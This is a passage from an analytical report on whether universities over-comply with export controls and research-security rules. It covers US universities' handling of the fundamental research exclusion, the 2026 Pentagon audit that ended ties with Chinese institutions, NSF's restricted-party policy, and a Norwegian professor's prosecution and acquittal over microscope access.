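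The universities had good reason to think otherwise. In its published questions and answers, BIS had said that a foreign graduate student did not need a licence to work in a laboratory if the research was fundamental, and it had not mentioned equipment. Hardy called the department's position "somewhat disingenuous".

The regulations defined "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. Read literally, this covers only technology for all six activities together, which a student would seldom receive. The Commerce Department was considering changing "and" to "or", so that instructions for operating a machine could meet the definition on their own.

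BIS expected that few transfers would need a licence. Hardy accepted that this might be true, but a university could not identify those few without working out which foreign nationals used which machines, and how. COGR and AAU's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004) expressed "grave concern". In talks with the universities, Commerce officials narrowed the claim. They said that a student who ran a machine in the ordinary way described in its manual, and learned nothing non-public about it, would not need a licence, but that one who read its source code, or modified it in a way that revealed its design, might need one.

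The current wording of Part 734, which dates from 2016, supports the auditors on the main point, since the exclusion does not apply to controlled technology released for the conduct of research. If that was the right reading all along, many universities had been doing too little to comply, though they acted in good faith and had an official answer to support them. Calfee and Craswell's model allows for this, since uncertainty about a rule can lead to under-compliance as well as over-compliance. An office that now keeps every foreign student away from every controlled machine is over-complying, at least if BIS still holds to what it told the universities in 2004.

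### Refusing controlled work on principle

In June 2002 an MIT faculty committee explained why the university refuses restrictions. It argued that MIT needs an open intellectual environment to do its job, and that the country ultimately suffers if universities "indiscriminately discourage or limit the open exchange of ideas". Stanford went to court over a confidentiality clause in a federal health grant, and a district court found the language unconstitutional in 1991. Years later, a university negotiated a change to an almost identical clause in a State Department grant. In 1984 Harvard negotiated quietly, according to its officials. In the 2003–04 survey Harvard and Stanford submitted three clauses each, against 18 from MIT. That could mean sponsors had learned not to ask Harvard and Stanford for restrictions, though the task force found that the number of clauses mostly corresponded to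 the amount of defence and security funding.

Refusing restricted research is not over-compliance if the motive is principle. One test is whether a university would still have reason to refuse if the government granted licences instantly and never punished honest mistakes. In those conditions, MIT's argument for openness and the University of California's policy against discrimination by citizenship would be just as strong. A university that accepts only open research to avoid legal risk, as AUECO says some do in part, would have much less reason to keep refusing. California's legislature had a reason unrelated to export law when it urged colleges in 1996 to refuse "gag" clauses. The University of California Academic Senate traces that resolution to one researcher's ordeal over publication.

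Universities are arguably less strict with commercial sponsors. In GAO's *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*, 92.4 per cent of 171 institutions had policies that let sponsors delay publication in some circumstances. Of 160 institutions asked about particular reasons, 94.4 per cent allowed a delay so that the sponsor could look for proprietary information. A delay is a smaller concession than a veto, because the paper still comes out. But the dual-use rules make much the same distinction, allowing sponsors to check for proprietary information but not to forbid publication. Where a university's principles follow the regulation that closely, the wish to keep the exclusion probably helped shape them.

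A routine contract clause is a better candidate for over-compliance. COGR and AAU reproduce a clause in which a university promises to obey all American export laws and to transfer no controlled item to a foreign person without any licence the law requires. This mostly restates the university's existing obligations. Under the current Part 734, a general reference to export control laws is not a specific national security control, so the clause alone should not make the university lose the fundamental research exclusion. A university that turned down an award because of the clause would be refusing permitted work. University offices were still uneasy, partly because the clause made the university solely responsible for determining whether anything it delivered was controlled. COGR and AAU report that the uncertainty produced "difficult and protracted negotiations".

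### Enforcement, audits and official advice

AUECO warns universities of federal audits, investigations and civil fines, and of prison for deliberate, criminal misconduct. An honest mistake about a publication clause is far from deliberate misconduct. Hardy mentions one university that the Treasury had recently sanctioned for funding a nonprofit foundation in an embargoed country, but that case did not involve the research exclusion.

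Official reviewers have mostly worried that the controls are too weak. In April 2004 the inspectors general of several departments repeated advice from 2000 that the government re-examine the exemptions for fundamental research, teaching and permanent residents. They objected that anyone could claim they intended to publish and later decide not to. In 2011 GAO found that the controls on deemed exports still needed improvement to prevent unauthorised releases, according to *GAO Report GAO-11-354*, a notice from NAFSA, an association of international educators.

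These reviews are poor evidence against over-compliance because they examined leaks, and a project that a compliance office was too nervous to approve cannot produce one. COGR and AAU, by contrast, set out to find burdens. Both sets of findings could be accurate, for different universities or even for different laboratories within one university.

The audits may have made some offices more cautious than actual enforcement would have. One 2004 audit recommended that the Pentagon put an export control clause into its contracts and made no allowance for fundamental research. Hardy predicted that contracting officers would use overly restrictive language to avoid blame. Three years later, the second survey found 26 clauses that named export controls, while the first had found almost none. The timing fits his prediction, but COGR and AAU also mention high turnover and widely varying knowledge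 of the rules among contracting staff.

A university in doubt can ask the regulator, but the answer may not resolve the doubt. BIS gives advisory opinions on whether an item needs a licence, but under Part 734 nobody may rely on such an opinion as a determination that the item is subject to the regulations. That is the main question for a university unsure whether its project still counts as fundamental research. The State Department handles questions about the arms rules separately.

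Official clarification can also add to the difficulty. In 2002 the State Department amended the arms regulations to help universities that build research satellites. The amendment let them export certain satellite hardware and information to institutions in allied countries without a licence. In return, the foreign partners had to guarantee that no researcher from a country outside the approved group would receive restricted information. Hardy points out that public information was already exempt, and thinks the amendment may have left satellite researchers with more conditions than before.

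### The claim that the exclusion is narrowing

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) argues that the exclusion may be narrowing in practice while its text stays the same. Directive 189 does remain in force, and the arms regulations still define fundamental research in the words that the AAU/COGR Task Force quoted in 2004, despite a proposed change on prepublication review that the National Academies warned in 2016 would "completely undermine" the exclusion. The dual-use text has been less stable, as the 2016 wording on technology that goes into research shows.

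Most of Mayer Brown's evidence concerns conditions on federal funding. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 led agencies to collect more information from universities and to require research security programmes. The National Science Foundation has restricted awards to people and institutions connected with certain foreign talent programmes. The BIOSECURE Act, passed in the defence authorisation for 2026, bars grant recipients from using designated biotechnology companies' equipment in federally funded work. The Pentagon's Section 1286 list increasingly affects who can get a grant. None of these measures changes what counts as fundamental research. A project that needs no export licence can still be ineligible for federal funds because of who is working on it, and an office that rejects it for that reason has not misread the export rules.

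The most drastic items on Mayer Brown's list were not law when the firm wrote it. A bill introduced in September 2025 would deny federal money for fundamental research with a broad class of Chinese universities. A failed amendment would have required universities to track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left their jobs. The firm also sells advice on these rules, and Langevoort and Rasmussen's argument about lawyers who overstate risk applies to client bulletins as much as to private memos.

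Its point about penalties is harder to discount. Each new security term in a federal award is another promise a university can break, and breaking it can bring a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue. The penalty for a mistake can therefore rise even if the definition of fundamental research doesn't change. The firm advises universities to look early for both security and legal risks in a collaboration. A university that follows this advice will sometimes turn down work it knows is lawful.

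## Cutting ties with Chinese institutions, 2018 to 2026

American universities and scientists were pulling back from China years before Congress barred the Pentagon from funding joint research with listed Chinese universities. At first, the government mostly put pressure on individual scientists, through prosecutions and through inquiries by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. It later turned to the universities' agreements, and in August 2026 the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to review theirs.

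### The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. In many of its academic cases, prosecutors instead charged professors with hiding a Chinese post, grant or recruitment contract from a federal funder. Holding such a post was usually legal, but lying about it on a grant application could be fraud.

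*The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted by then. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. A federal judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, ruling that no rational jury could find he had meant to defraud NASA. But Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to lying on NIH grant applications and received 37 months in prison. Prosecutors said he had used about $4.1 million in grants to build up Chinese expertise in his field.

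The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who announced the decision, said he had found no sign that prejudice drove the cases, but conceded that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

From 2018, NIH wrote to universities about scientists it thought had concealed foreign ties and asked the universities to investigate them. Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Pall of Suspicion* (Science, 2023) that 103 of the 246 scientists named in the letters had lost their jobs. About four in five of the 246 identified as Asian, and 91 per cent of the collaborations in question were with China.

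The universities made those dismissals knowing that NIH could withhold their funding. But NIH required scientists to disclose foreign support, so dismissing a scientist for hiding it was not over-compliance. Some universities may have dismissed people for lapses that called for a correction and a warning, but the totals cannot show how many such dismissals there were.

### What scientists chose for themselves

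*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences) reports the best-known survey of the period, which covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, the last months of the China Initiative. Of the respondents, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, and many cited fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures.

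The survey also found that 65 per cent of respondents were worried about collaborating with China. R&D World has cited the same percentage for "researchers" in general, which is misleading if it comes from this survey. Participation was voluntary, so frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond. The survey also measured feelings and intentions, so some of the worried scientists may have carried on as before.

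In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (PNAS, 2024), Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang tracked the publications of more than 113,000 scientists in the United States from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with those who had collaborated with colleagues in other foreign countries, on the assumption that the two groups would have followed roughly parallel trends after 2018 if the NIH inquiries had no effect. The scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive relative to the other group, and the gap was clearer when influential papers counted for more. The gap was also wider in fields that had depended more on NIH money and worked more with China.

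The comparison controls for any trend that affected international science as a whole, but less well for events specific to China, such as its border closure during the pandemic, which fell within the study period. The data also don't show whether a paper was lost because a dean forbade the project or because the scientist let it lapse.

That difference matters because over-compliance is something an institution does. A professor who stops answering emails from Shanghai may have the same fear as a compliance officer, but clearer advice to the officer may not reach the professor. For this period, there is much better evidence about professors than about institutions. One of the few statements about institutions comes from Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education (ACE), which represents college and university presidents. She said in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships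 with foreign institutions* (2026), an Associated Press report published by CityNews, that most ACE members had moved away from research partnerships with institutions on the Pentagon's list in the years after it first appeared.

### The Section 1286 list and the funding ban

The list takes its name from Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. ACE helped to develop the first version during President Trump's first term. On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon published an update with 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The University of Illinois told its researchers that more than 25 were new. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'* reported that the recent additions included Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading civilian universities.

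The list's main legal effect comes from Section 238 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which Congress extended to 2026 funds in Section 215 of the following year's act. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), the Pentagon may not award a university money "for the specific purposes of conducting fundamental research" in collaboration with a listed academic institution or anyone it employs. Export controls mostly don't apply to fundamental research, so the Pentagon can be barred from funding a project that needs no export licence.

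This ban applies to projects, so the quoted text does not stop a university from running a student exchange with Fudan while taking Pentagon money for a radar project that does not involve Fudan.

According to the same analysis, Congress defined "collaboration" broadly. The Pentagon uses a narrower reading when it reviews proposals. Under its 2026 decision matrix, a guide for reviewers, collaboration means research that the proposal identifies and that the applicants would carry out with a listed body or its employees (Department of War, 2026). A researcher with recent co-authors at a listed institution must take steps to reduce the risk, but reviewers should not reject the proposal because of those co-authors. Students at a listed university do not count as affiliated with it.

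An assistant secretary can waive the ban for an individual grant or contract if doing so serves national security. A university worried about a student exchange cannot use the waiver, because there is no grant for it to cover.

The Pentagon's own policy goes further than Section 238. It bars funding for fundamental research done in collaboration with bodies on any of 13 government lists, or with their equipment. The matrix separates this policy from the statutory requirements, but the introduction to the July list, in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, combines the two. The introduction also extends the ban to "all employees of such institutions" just after a sentence about American universities and another about listed entities. Under the statute, this phrase refers to employees of the listed institutions, but a hurried reader could think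 it means everyone at the American university.

Checking a name against the Pentagon's list takes some care because the list sometimes covers only part of a university. The Pentagon listed a single defence laboratory at each of Shenzhen, Central South and Huazhong universities, and only a centre for security studies at Tsinghua. Yet the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with 'countries of concern'* (2026) names Tsinghua University among the listed entities with which UCLA has collaborated. A compliance office that made the same mistake would reject a great deal of permitted research.

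A related ban bars a whole university from receiving any Pentagon funds if it hosts a Confucius Institute, a language and culture centre backed by the Chinese government. Any cultural institute that the Chinese government funds counts as a Confucius Institute, whatever its name. In Craswell and Calfee's model, this is a large jump in the penalty at an unclear threshold. A university therefore has far more reason to close a harmless language programme under this ban than to close a student exchange under Section 238.

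### The August order

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their "academic, financial and research collaborations" with foreign entities of concern and to report by 31 August. Doing so was a condition of eligibility for future federal research funding (Department of War, 2026). The universities had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed and adopt strict plans to reduce the risk, "including the termination of problematic partnerships", but the release did not define "problematic".

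The order went well beyond Section 238, which bars only particular Pentagon awards. It covered academic and financial ties as well as research, and it threatened federal research funding in general. A university could correctly conclude that an exchange programme was lawful under the statute and still fear for its grants.

The phrase "foreign entities of concern" added to the doubt. The release referred to the Section 1286 list and to organisations associated with "rebranded" Confucius Institutes. But the Pentagon's decision matrix uses a definition from another statute, which covers any foreign entity that the Chinese government owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. That seems to include every public university in China. A researcher who received money from such an entity in the past five years must take steps to reduce the risk before the Pentagon will fund a proposal. A professor whom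 a Chinese university paid to teach on a joint degree, even in a harmless subject, might therefore have trouble getting Pentagon funding later.

The Pentagon did not publish the letters or name the recipients, though a US official gave the names to MeriTalk. The recipients ranged from Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins to Drake University in Iowa and Northeastern State University in Oklahoma. The Pentagon gives Cornell more than $50 million a year for research, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Among 30 Institutions Asked by Pentagon to Audit Foreign Ties* (2026), while Drake said it had no current Pentagon contracts or grants.

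Two weeks was hardly enough time for a large university to find every agreement its departments had signed, let alone get an official answer about the doubtful ones. In the analysis on Mondaq, outside lawyers advised every American university to consider auditing itself, and listed possible consequences from lost funding to the prosecution of individual faculty. Langevoort and Rasmussen's point about lawyers who overstate risk may apply here, though the regulator was also making threats.

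Two universities among the 30 gave their researchers different advice. After the July update, the University of Illinois urged researchers to use "extreme caution" before entering, continuing or expanding even informal collaborations. Penn State's advice was milder. According to its *Town hall discusses research security, global collaboration in a shifting world* (2026), Andrew Read, the senior vice president for research, told more than 600 people not to avoid international collaboration, but said that work that once seemed routine might now need review. He also objected to a separate federal proposal for broad approval requirements because it would slow low-risk collaborations.

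### What the universities ended

The Pentagon announced the results on 19 October. It said all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the relationships it had identified with listed entities, through more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to the text of its release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. These actions included "precautionary terminations" of ties with entities that were not on the list. The department did not report how many of the actions were precautionary.

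Sing Tao Daily's *五角大樓要求大學審查中國合作關係 部分校方拒絕全面切割* (2026) relays the Washington Post's findings from documents from 17 of the universities. Most of the universities told the Pentagon that they had already decided to end the ties in question, or that the ties involved no sensitive technology or military research. Six planned to keep at least some links with Chinese universities. The figure of "more than 80" is therefore not a count of partnerships that ended because of the audit.

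| University | Chinese partner | On the July list? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma State | Fudan | Yes | Ended a graduate programme in hotel and tourism management, and a student exchange |
| Oklahoma State | Sun Yat-sen | Yes | Ending its agreements, including a student exchange |
| North Carolina at Chapel Hill | Fudan | Yes | Ending a study-abroad programme |
| Texas at Austin | Shanghai Jiao Tong | Yes | Ending an undergraduate exchange |
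| Texas at Austin | Shanghai University | No | Ending an agreement |
| Virginia Tech | Xidian | Yes | Closing an undergraduate programme early |
| Southern Illinois, Carbondale | Shenyang Aerospace | Yes | Ended an agreement after the Pentagon insisted |
| Drake | Qingdao | No | Plans to keep a joint degree with about 500 students |

Oklahoma State told the Pentagon that its two agreements with Fudan involved no sensitive, export-controlled or Pentagon-funded research, and so carried no risk of leaking any. It ended them anyway, citing extreme caution, according to World Journal's *國防部令切斷與中國關係 部分大學拒絕*. North Carolina also said that its Fudan programme had nothing to do with sensitive research.

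Virginia Tech's case shows why the total is hard to interpret. In 2025 the university decided to wind down its programme with Xidian University. It stopped admitting students but planned to let those already enrolled continue until 2029. After the audit began, it moved the closure up to the end of the current academic year, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). It was unclear what would happen to the enrolled students. The change shortened the programme by about two years, but a count of terminations would record the loss of a whole programme. When the Pentagon also asked about Shandong University, Virginia Tech replied that active collaboration had stopped in 2019 and that recent joint papers came from earlier work.

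The pressure is easier to see at Southern Illinois, where a Pentagon official wrote to the university about ties with nine Chinese entities. The university answered that it had no active work with them and saw no need to cut them all off. The department then pointed out that Shenyang Aerospace University had recently joined the list, and Southern Illinois ended its agreement with that school. KBSI's *SIU Carbondale among 30 universities ordered to review foreign partnerships* describes a relationship of more than a decade, with agreements that were to run until 2028. Southern Illinois had interpreted its obligations narrowly and gave way on one partner when the regulator insisted, so an overcautious compliance office does not explain why it ended the agreement.

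Drake University kept its joint degree with Qingdao University although the government had raised concerns about it. Drake's president, Marty Martin, said that Qingdao was not on any relevant list and that Drake followed the federal research security rules. Drake had little Pentagon funding at risk, but it could have lost about 500 students by ending the program. The model predicts that an institution in this situation will insist on its legal position. One case can't confirm the model, and Drake's leaders may have been more certain of what the law required.

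The Pentagon's undersecretary for research, Emil Michael, nonetheless said the department had gone "30-for-30" in working with universities to end relationships with malign foreign entities. This fits Drake's account only if the department did not count Qingdao or accepted safeguards instead of termination.

### Praise for exceeding the minimum

The Pentagon named seven universities that had gone "above and beyond": Oklahoma State, Penn State, North Carolina, South Carolina, Southern California, Texas and Virginia Tech. Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary for science and technology, praised them for "bold, self-initiated steps" instead of "settling for minimum compliance". His office is also the one that can grant waivers under Section 238.

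In Craswell and Calfee's model, such praise works as a small reward for each refusal. The invented university from the earlier example, with a penalty of 100 and a spread of 10, stopped near project 33 of 100. If each project is worth 1 to the university and praise for each refusal is worth 0.2, the stopping point moves only from about 33 to about 32. But an officer who feels only a tenth of each project's benefit gains 0.1 by approving a project and 0.2 by refusing it, and so would do best to refuse all 100, even if the law were perfectly clear.

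Real administrators answer to professors and students and will not refuse everything, but the example still suggests that the ties they value least are most at risk. A large laboratory partnership has defenders on campus, while administrators may value a dormant exchange agreement less than a line in a press release.

Other universities can also infer from the praise how the funder will judge them. In the same release, the Pentagon said it would keep assessing universities that retained "problematic relationships" with listed entities, and Michael put institutions that fell short "on notice". A university that had done only what the law required could reasonably wonder whether that would be enough next time.

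The seven acted in August, before the praise, so it could have influenced them only if they expected it. The threat to their funding is the more likely cause. Any effect of the praise would show up in later audits and among universities that have not yet received a letter.

### The National Science Foundation's notice

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, announced a similar policy on 8 July 2026. It told grant recipients that its money could not support research collaborations with entities on certain government lists, or with their employees. Lead researchers on an award could not hold a post at a restricted entity or accept research support from one. According to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*, the policy covered 12 lists and followed the Pentagon's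 approach.

NSF had taken a different approach two years earlier. Its then chief of research security, Rebecca Keiser, introduced a system for weighing the risk of individual proposals and warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk". The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) takes the quotation from a report by Mervis in *Science*.

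Both the researchers and a university official would have to sign an attestation with each proposal, telling the funder whether the project falls under a rule, with penalties if the statement is wrong. The law firm Steptoe warns in an analysis on Mondaq (2026) that a false attestation could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act. That act covers false statements made knowingly or recklessly, so an honest mistake after a proper check should not violate it. A university may still want to avoid a court case over whether its check was adequate.

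The notice left out several things a university would need to know before signing. NSF did not define collaboration, so Steptoe tells recipients to examine joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data, projects involving many institutions, and even purchases of standard research tools from a listed company. NSF gave no effective date, saying only that it intended to begin in fiscal year 2027, which started on 1 October 2026. It was also unclear whether the policy would apply to existing awards. In a reminder sent some time after 4 August, the University of Kentucky still described the policy as forthcoming.

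*Science*, as excerpted in the DC Sociological Society's *New NSF policy would ban almost all collaborations with Chinese scientists* (2026), reported a ban on collaborations between all NSF-funded scientists and nearly all Chinese research institutions. Steptoe describes a narrower ban on collaboration, covering only research funded by the NSF award. A chemist with an NSF grant could apparently still write a paper with a colleague at Fudan on a separate project, if the chemist held no post at Fudan and took no research support from it. A scientist who had read only the headline would probably drop the paper.

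Steptoe also wants universities to stop letting professors prepare NSF applications largely on their own, and to have specialist staff run a central review. The staff could catch real violations and tell nervous professors when a project is allowed, but every proposal would have to pass through one more office that can stop it.

The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill introduced in May 2026, would extend a ban of this kind to federally funded research generally. A university that ends a partnership now may be responding to the rules it expects as much as to the current ones.

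### The government's case and the universities' reply

The government argues that Chinese institutions use open American research to strengthen China's military. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, with other House committees, investigated for two years, examined thousands of academic and government records, and concluded that the party was exploiting American research institutions for military and technological gain. On this view, a university is badly placed to judge its own partners because it sees only a student exchange, while the government may know what else the partner does.

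Two House committee chairmen also wrote to Oakland University, Eastern Michigan University and the University of Detroit Mercy about Chinese partners linked to advanced military technology. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the letters focused on dual-use research, federal grants and ties to the Chinese military.

The Ohio State settlement is more concrete evidence, but it concerns disclosure. According to Military Times, the university agreed in August 2026 to pay $2.1 million over civil allegations that it had failed to disclose employees' affiliations with Chinese institutions in connection with NASA and NSF projects. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true, and this account gives no indication that research went to a weapons programme. It does show that an omission on a form can cost a university money, so compliance offices have reason to worry about penalties.

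Zheng's conviction is better evidence of diverted research, because he admitted making false statements and prosecutors traced the grants to work for China. But he deceived his funder, so his case has little bearing on a hotel management degree that the university ran openly.

The Pentagon says it has confirmed that the 130 listed institutions engaged in activities that make others more likely to misappropriate American research. It published the names without giving a reason for each one. That may protect intelligence sources, but it means a university cannot judge whether the danger is limited to a partner's radar laboratory or extends to its business school.

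According to an NBC News story reposted by George Mason University, a report found that roughly 90 of China's more than 3,000 universities had direct ties to the military and security establishment. The report said that these few were the main problem and that not all collaboration was risky. This supports keeping a list of such universities more strongly than it supports cutting ties with those not on it.

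Spreitzer, speaking for ACE, objected that the August announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She pointed out that ACE had helped to create the list and that universities had always worked with the government on security concerns, and she worried that they would be held liable for partnerships that began before the list existed. This last concern has some force in the case of Shenyang Aerospace, which the Pentagon listed long after Southern Illinois began working with it. ACE represents the universities under audit, so its account of how far they had already withdrawn is not independent.

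The government could also cite this history in its defense. If the Pentagon can list a university's partner of ten years in July and demand that the partnership end in August, a careful university has reason to leave before the next update. Some of the precautionary terminations may have been based on guesses about which partners would be listed next.

### Whether the precautionary terminations were over-compliance

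The conduct was probably lawful. Section 238 applies only to partners on the Section 1286 list, and even with them it bars only certain Pentagon-funded research. A particular tie could still have been unlawful for another reason, such as involving controlled technology or a partner under sanctions. By the Pentagon's own account, the institution refused or restricted the conduct, which meets the second condition.

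The motive is hard to establish. In the clearest named example, the University of Texas at Austin ended its agreement with Shanghai University out of caution. It may have feared losing grants, which would meet the test for over-compliance. It may also have learned something worrying about its partner, or decided that an inactive agreement was not worth defending. If the Pentagon privately asked for the termination, as it did with Shenyang Aerospace, the university was obeying its funder, and the excess was in the Pentagon's request.

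Oklahoma State's decision about Fudan is a stronger case of over-compliance, although Fudan is on the list and the Pentagon would presumably not call the termination precautionary. The university said the programmes carried no research risk but ended them, citing caution, while its federal funding was under threat. The government's public answer to the Massachusetts ban helped to end it, whereas in 2026 the regulator held up Oklahoma State as an example.

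UCLA now restricts the transfer of sensitive personal data and biological samples to China and five other countries because Justice Department and NIH rules require it. These limits, announced the same week as the audit results, should therefore not be added to the total.

Classifying the precautionary terminations would require knowing how many there were, which partners they involved and whether the Pentagon had raised those partners first. The universities' reports would contain much of this information. A comparison with similar universities that received no letter would also help. If those universities closed exchange programmes at the same rate over the same months, falling enrolment or the general state of relations with China would explain the closures better than the audit.

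## The prosecution of a professor in Trondheim and what his university changed

The American universities cut their Chinese ties under a threat to their funding, while at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, a professor faced prison. In 2022 a court sentenced the German-Iranian professor to prison for letting four visiting Iranian doctoral students use an electron microscope without an export licence. An appeal court acquitted him a year later. By then NTNU had tightened its procedures, and there is little sign that the acquittal led it to relax them.

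### The Norwegian rule on knowledge

Norwegian export law covers knowledge as well as goods. According to Utenriksdepartementet's *Veileder for eksport av teknologi* (2025), the Norwegian Foreign Ministry's guide to the rules, even oral training of a foreign citizen in Norway can count as an export, similar to a "deemed export" in American law. The ministry controls knowledge because a person who has a controlled object may be able to copy parts of it, while a person who knows how to make it can produce any number, and because knowledge is hard to take back.

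The law, read literally, would require a university to get a licence before sharing controlled knowledge with any foreigner. But according to NTNU's *Control of knowledge transfer*, a page of instructions for its staff, the official guidelines apply mainly to citizens of countries that are under export restrictions or suspected of work on weapons of mass destruction. No complete list of these countries exists, so the university must judge each case that falls outside the sanctions. Iranians always need a licence or prior authorisation to use equipment or knowledge listed in Norway's separate Iran regulation.

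A scanning electron microscope uses a beam of electrons to show the fine structure of a surface. In *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), Håvard Rustad Markussen writes that companies have sold these microscopes since the 1960s. The rector of the University of Oslo called them the "knife and fork" of a materials laboratory, but Norwegian law classes them as dual-use because researchers can also use them to study the aluminium alloys in centrifuges that enrich nuclear material.

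### From a crowded laboratory to a prison sentence

The students used the microscope in late 2018 and early 2019. According to Times Higher Education's *Norway jails researcher who let Iranians use microscope* (2022), the professor had told senior staff in advance about three of the four students. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Norwegian court convicts scientist who let Iranian students use microscope* adds that he had not mentioned the microscope. Senior staff found out only when a colleague complained that the nanomechanical laboratory was too busy.

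NTNU barred the professor from the laboratory, told the police and asked a law firm, Simonsen Vogt Wiig, to investigate. The firm concluded that he had breached his contract, and told NTNU to clarify who could approve visitors and which guidelines applied to them. Police arrested him in December 2019. NTNU fired him, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, and by the time of his conviction he was working at a university in Qatar. Markussen's statement that the case ended his academic career therefore seems too strong, at least for 2022.

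The contract's requirements were separate from the licensing rules. The department's approval of a visitor did not remove any need for a licence, and exempt research might not require one even if nobody had approved the visitor. NTNU could therefore be right that the professor had breached his contract even if the prosecutors were wrong that he had committed a crime.

Prosecutors accused him of violating the export control rules and the sanctions on Iran. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Charges Professor with Violating Sanctions on Iran*, one prosecutor said the visitors had access to knowledge that could be useful to Iran's nuclear programme. The prosecutors sought 18 months in prison, according to Forskerforum, a Norwegian magazine for researchers. In November 2022 Oslo District Court sentenced him to eight months. The judges thought he might have helped Iran's nuclear weapons programme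 by letting the students examine metal alloys with potential military uses. They had already taken four months off the sentence because of "deficient routines" in his department, including a lack of clear guidelines on who could use the microscope.

Olav Bolland, the dean of engineering, said after the verdict that the professor had abused the trust placed in him and deprived NTNU and the ministry of the chance to carry out export controls. Before the trial, in Times Higher Education's *Norwegian universities fear EU exclusion under technology rules*, he had called the rules "very general" and said there was a "grey area" in which someone could misjudge whether a licence was necessary.

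### The reasoning of the acquittal

In December 2023 Forskerforum reported that the professor had been cleared of breaking the export control rules and the Iran sanctions. According to Markussen, the appeal court noted that using a scanning electron microscope needs no licence if the use is basic research and knowledge of it is already public. Both conditions applied to the professor and his guests. Markussen, who wants governments to abandon the dual-use concept, gives the court's reasoning in a single sentence and does not include the evidence that persuaded the judges on either point.

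The court could have ruled differently on basic research. While the case was under way, the Foreign Ministry proposed new export control rules and took the view that sharing doctoral-level knowledge in technological fields would not normally count as basic research. The control lists define basic research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. In its *Høringsinnspill til eksportkontrollforskriften* (2022), NTNU called this definition narrow and unclear, and warned that most Norwegian research in science and technology would fall outside it. A year later the appeal court accepted that doctoral students in an engineering department had been doing basic research, which a compliance office following the ministry's view in 2022 would probably have stopped.

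Despite the acquittal, a professor whose work turns out not to be exempt can face charges personally. The ministry's guide cites an appeal judgment numbered LB-2023-40228, probably the one in this case, as authority that individuals can breach the duty to apply for a licence.

### What NTNU changed

One of the professor's former colleagues told the appeal court that he had never applied for a licence before training Iranian and Chinese doctoral students and postdocs on the same kind of microscope. Nobody at the university had raised security concerns. After the conviction, he said, NTNU imposed strict requirements for licence applications and began thorough background checks on new staff and even guest researchers. He testified that "everything goes through the head of security at the university."

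Some of the tightening began earlier and had other causes. In 2019 NTNU added a clause to its job advertisements saying it would not recruit candidates whose applications conflicted with export control law. It told the ministry it did so because restrictions on recruiting from high-risk countries were becoming stricter. The clause also addressed the legal requirement that Norwegian state employers hire the best-qualified applicant, since NTNU's position is that someone who fails an advertised requirement is not qualified.

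Under the current instructions, academic staff fill in a form to assess whether their field contains controlled knowledge, and send it to a central adviser or follow their faculty's procedure. NTNU wants to have the licence before anyone signs an employment contract. It requires a specific assessment of doctoral candidates in ten fields, including mathematics and medicine, and warns that the list is not exhaustive. Even if nothing in a project is on a control list, staff must consider a "catch-all" provision for unlisted technology. The instructions refer staff to official guidelines but do not mention the exemptions for basic research and public knowledge that led to the NTNU professor's acquittal.

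Applying for a licence that the law requires is not over-compliance, and the earlier practice the colleague described may have been too lax in some cases. The new practice is excessive when the university insists on a licence for plainly exempt work because it fears another prosecution. Markussen believes this is happening, and writes that administrators want to keep the authorities "away from their doorstep", but he does not name any at NTNU who said so. The district court had also given the university a reason to write stricter procedures by blaming the old ones when it cut the professor's sentence.

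Much of the burden is delay. Seyed Ali Amirshahi, an Iranian associate professor of computer science at NTNU, estimates in *Export control is here to stay* that candidates from outside NATO wait nine to twelve months between interview and clearance. One security officer handled every application in his faculty, alongside other duties. He describes candidates who gave up after more than a year and took posts in Denmark and Sweden. A master's graduate his group wanted to hire had to leave Norway because his visa expired before the licence arrived. Even people who had used the equipment as students had to go through the process again for a new post. Amirshahi writes as a frustrated employer, but NTNU had also warned the ministry in 2022 that it would lose good applicants if processing was slow.

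### The hiring figures

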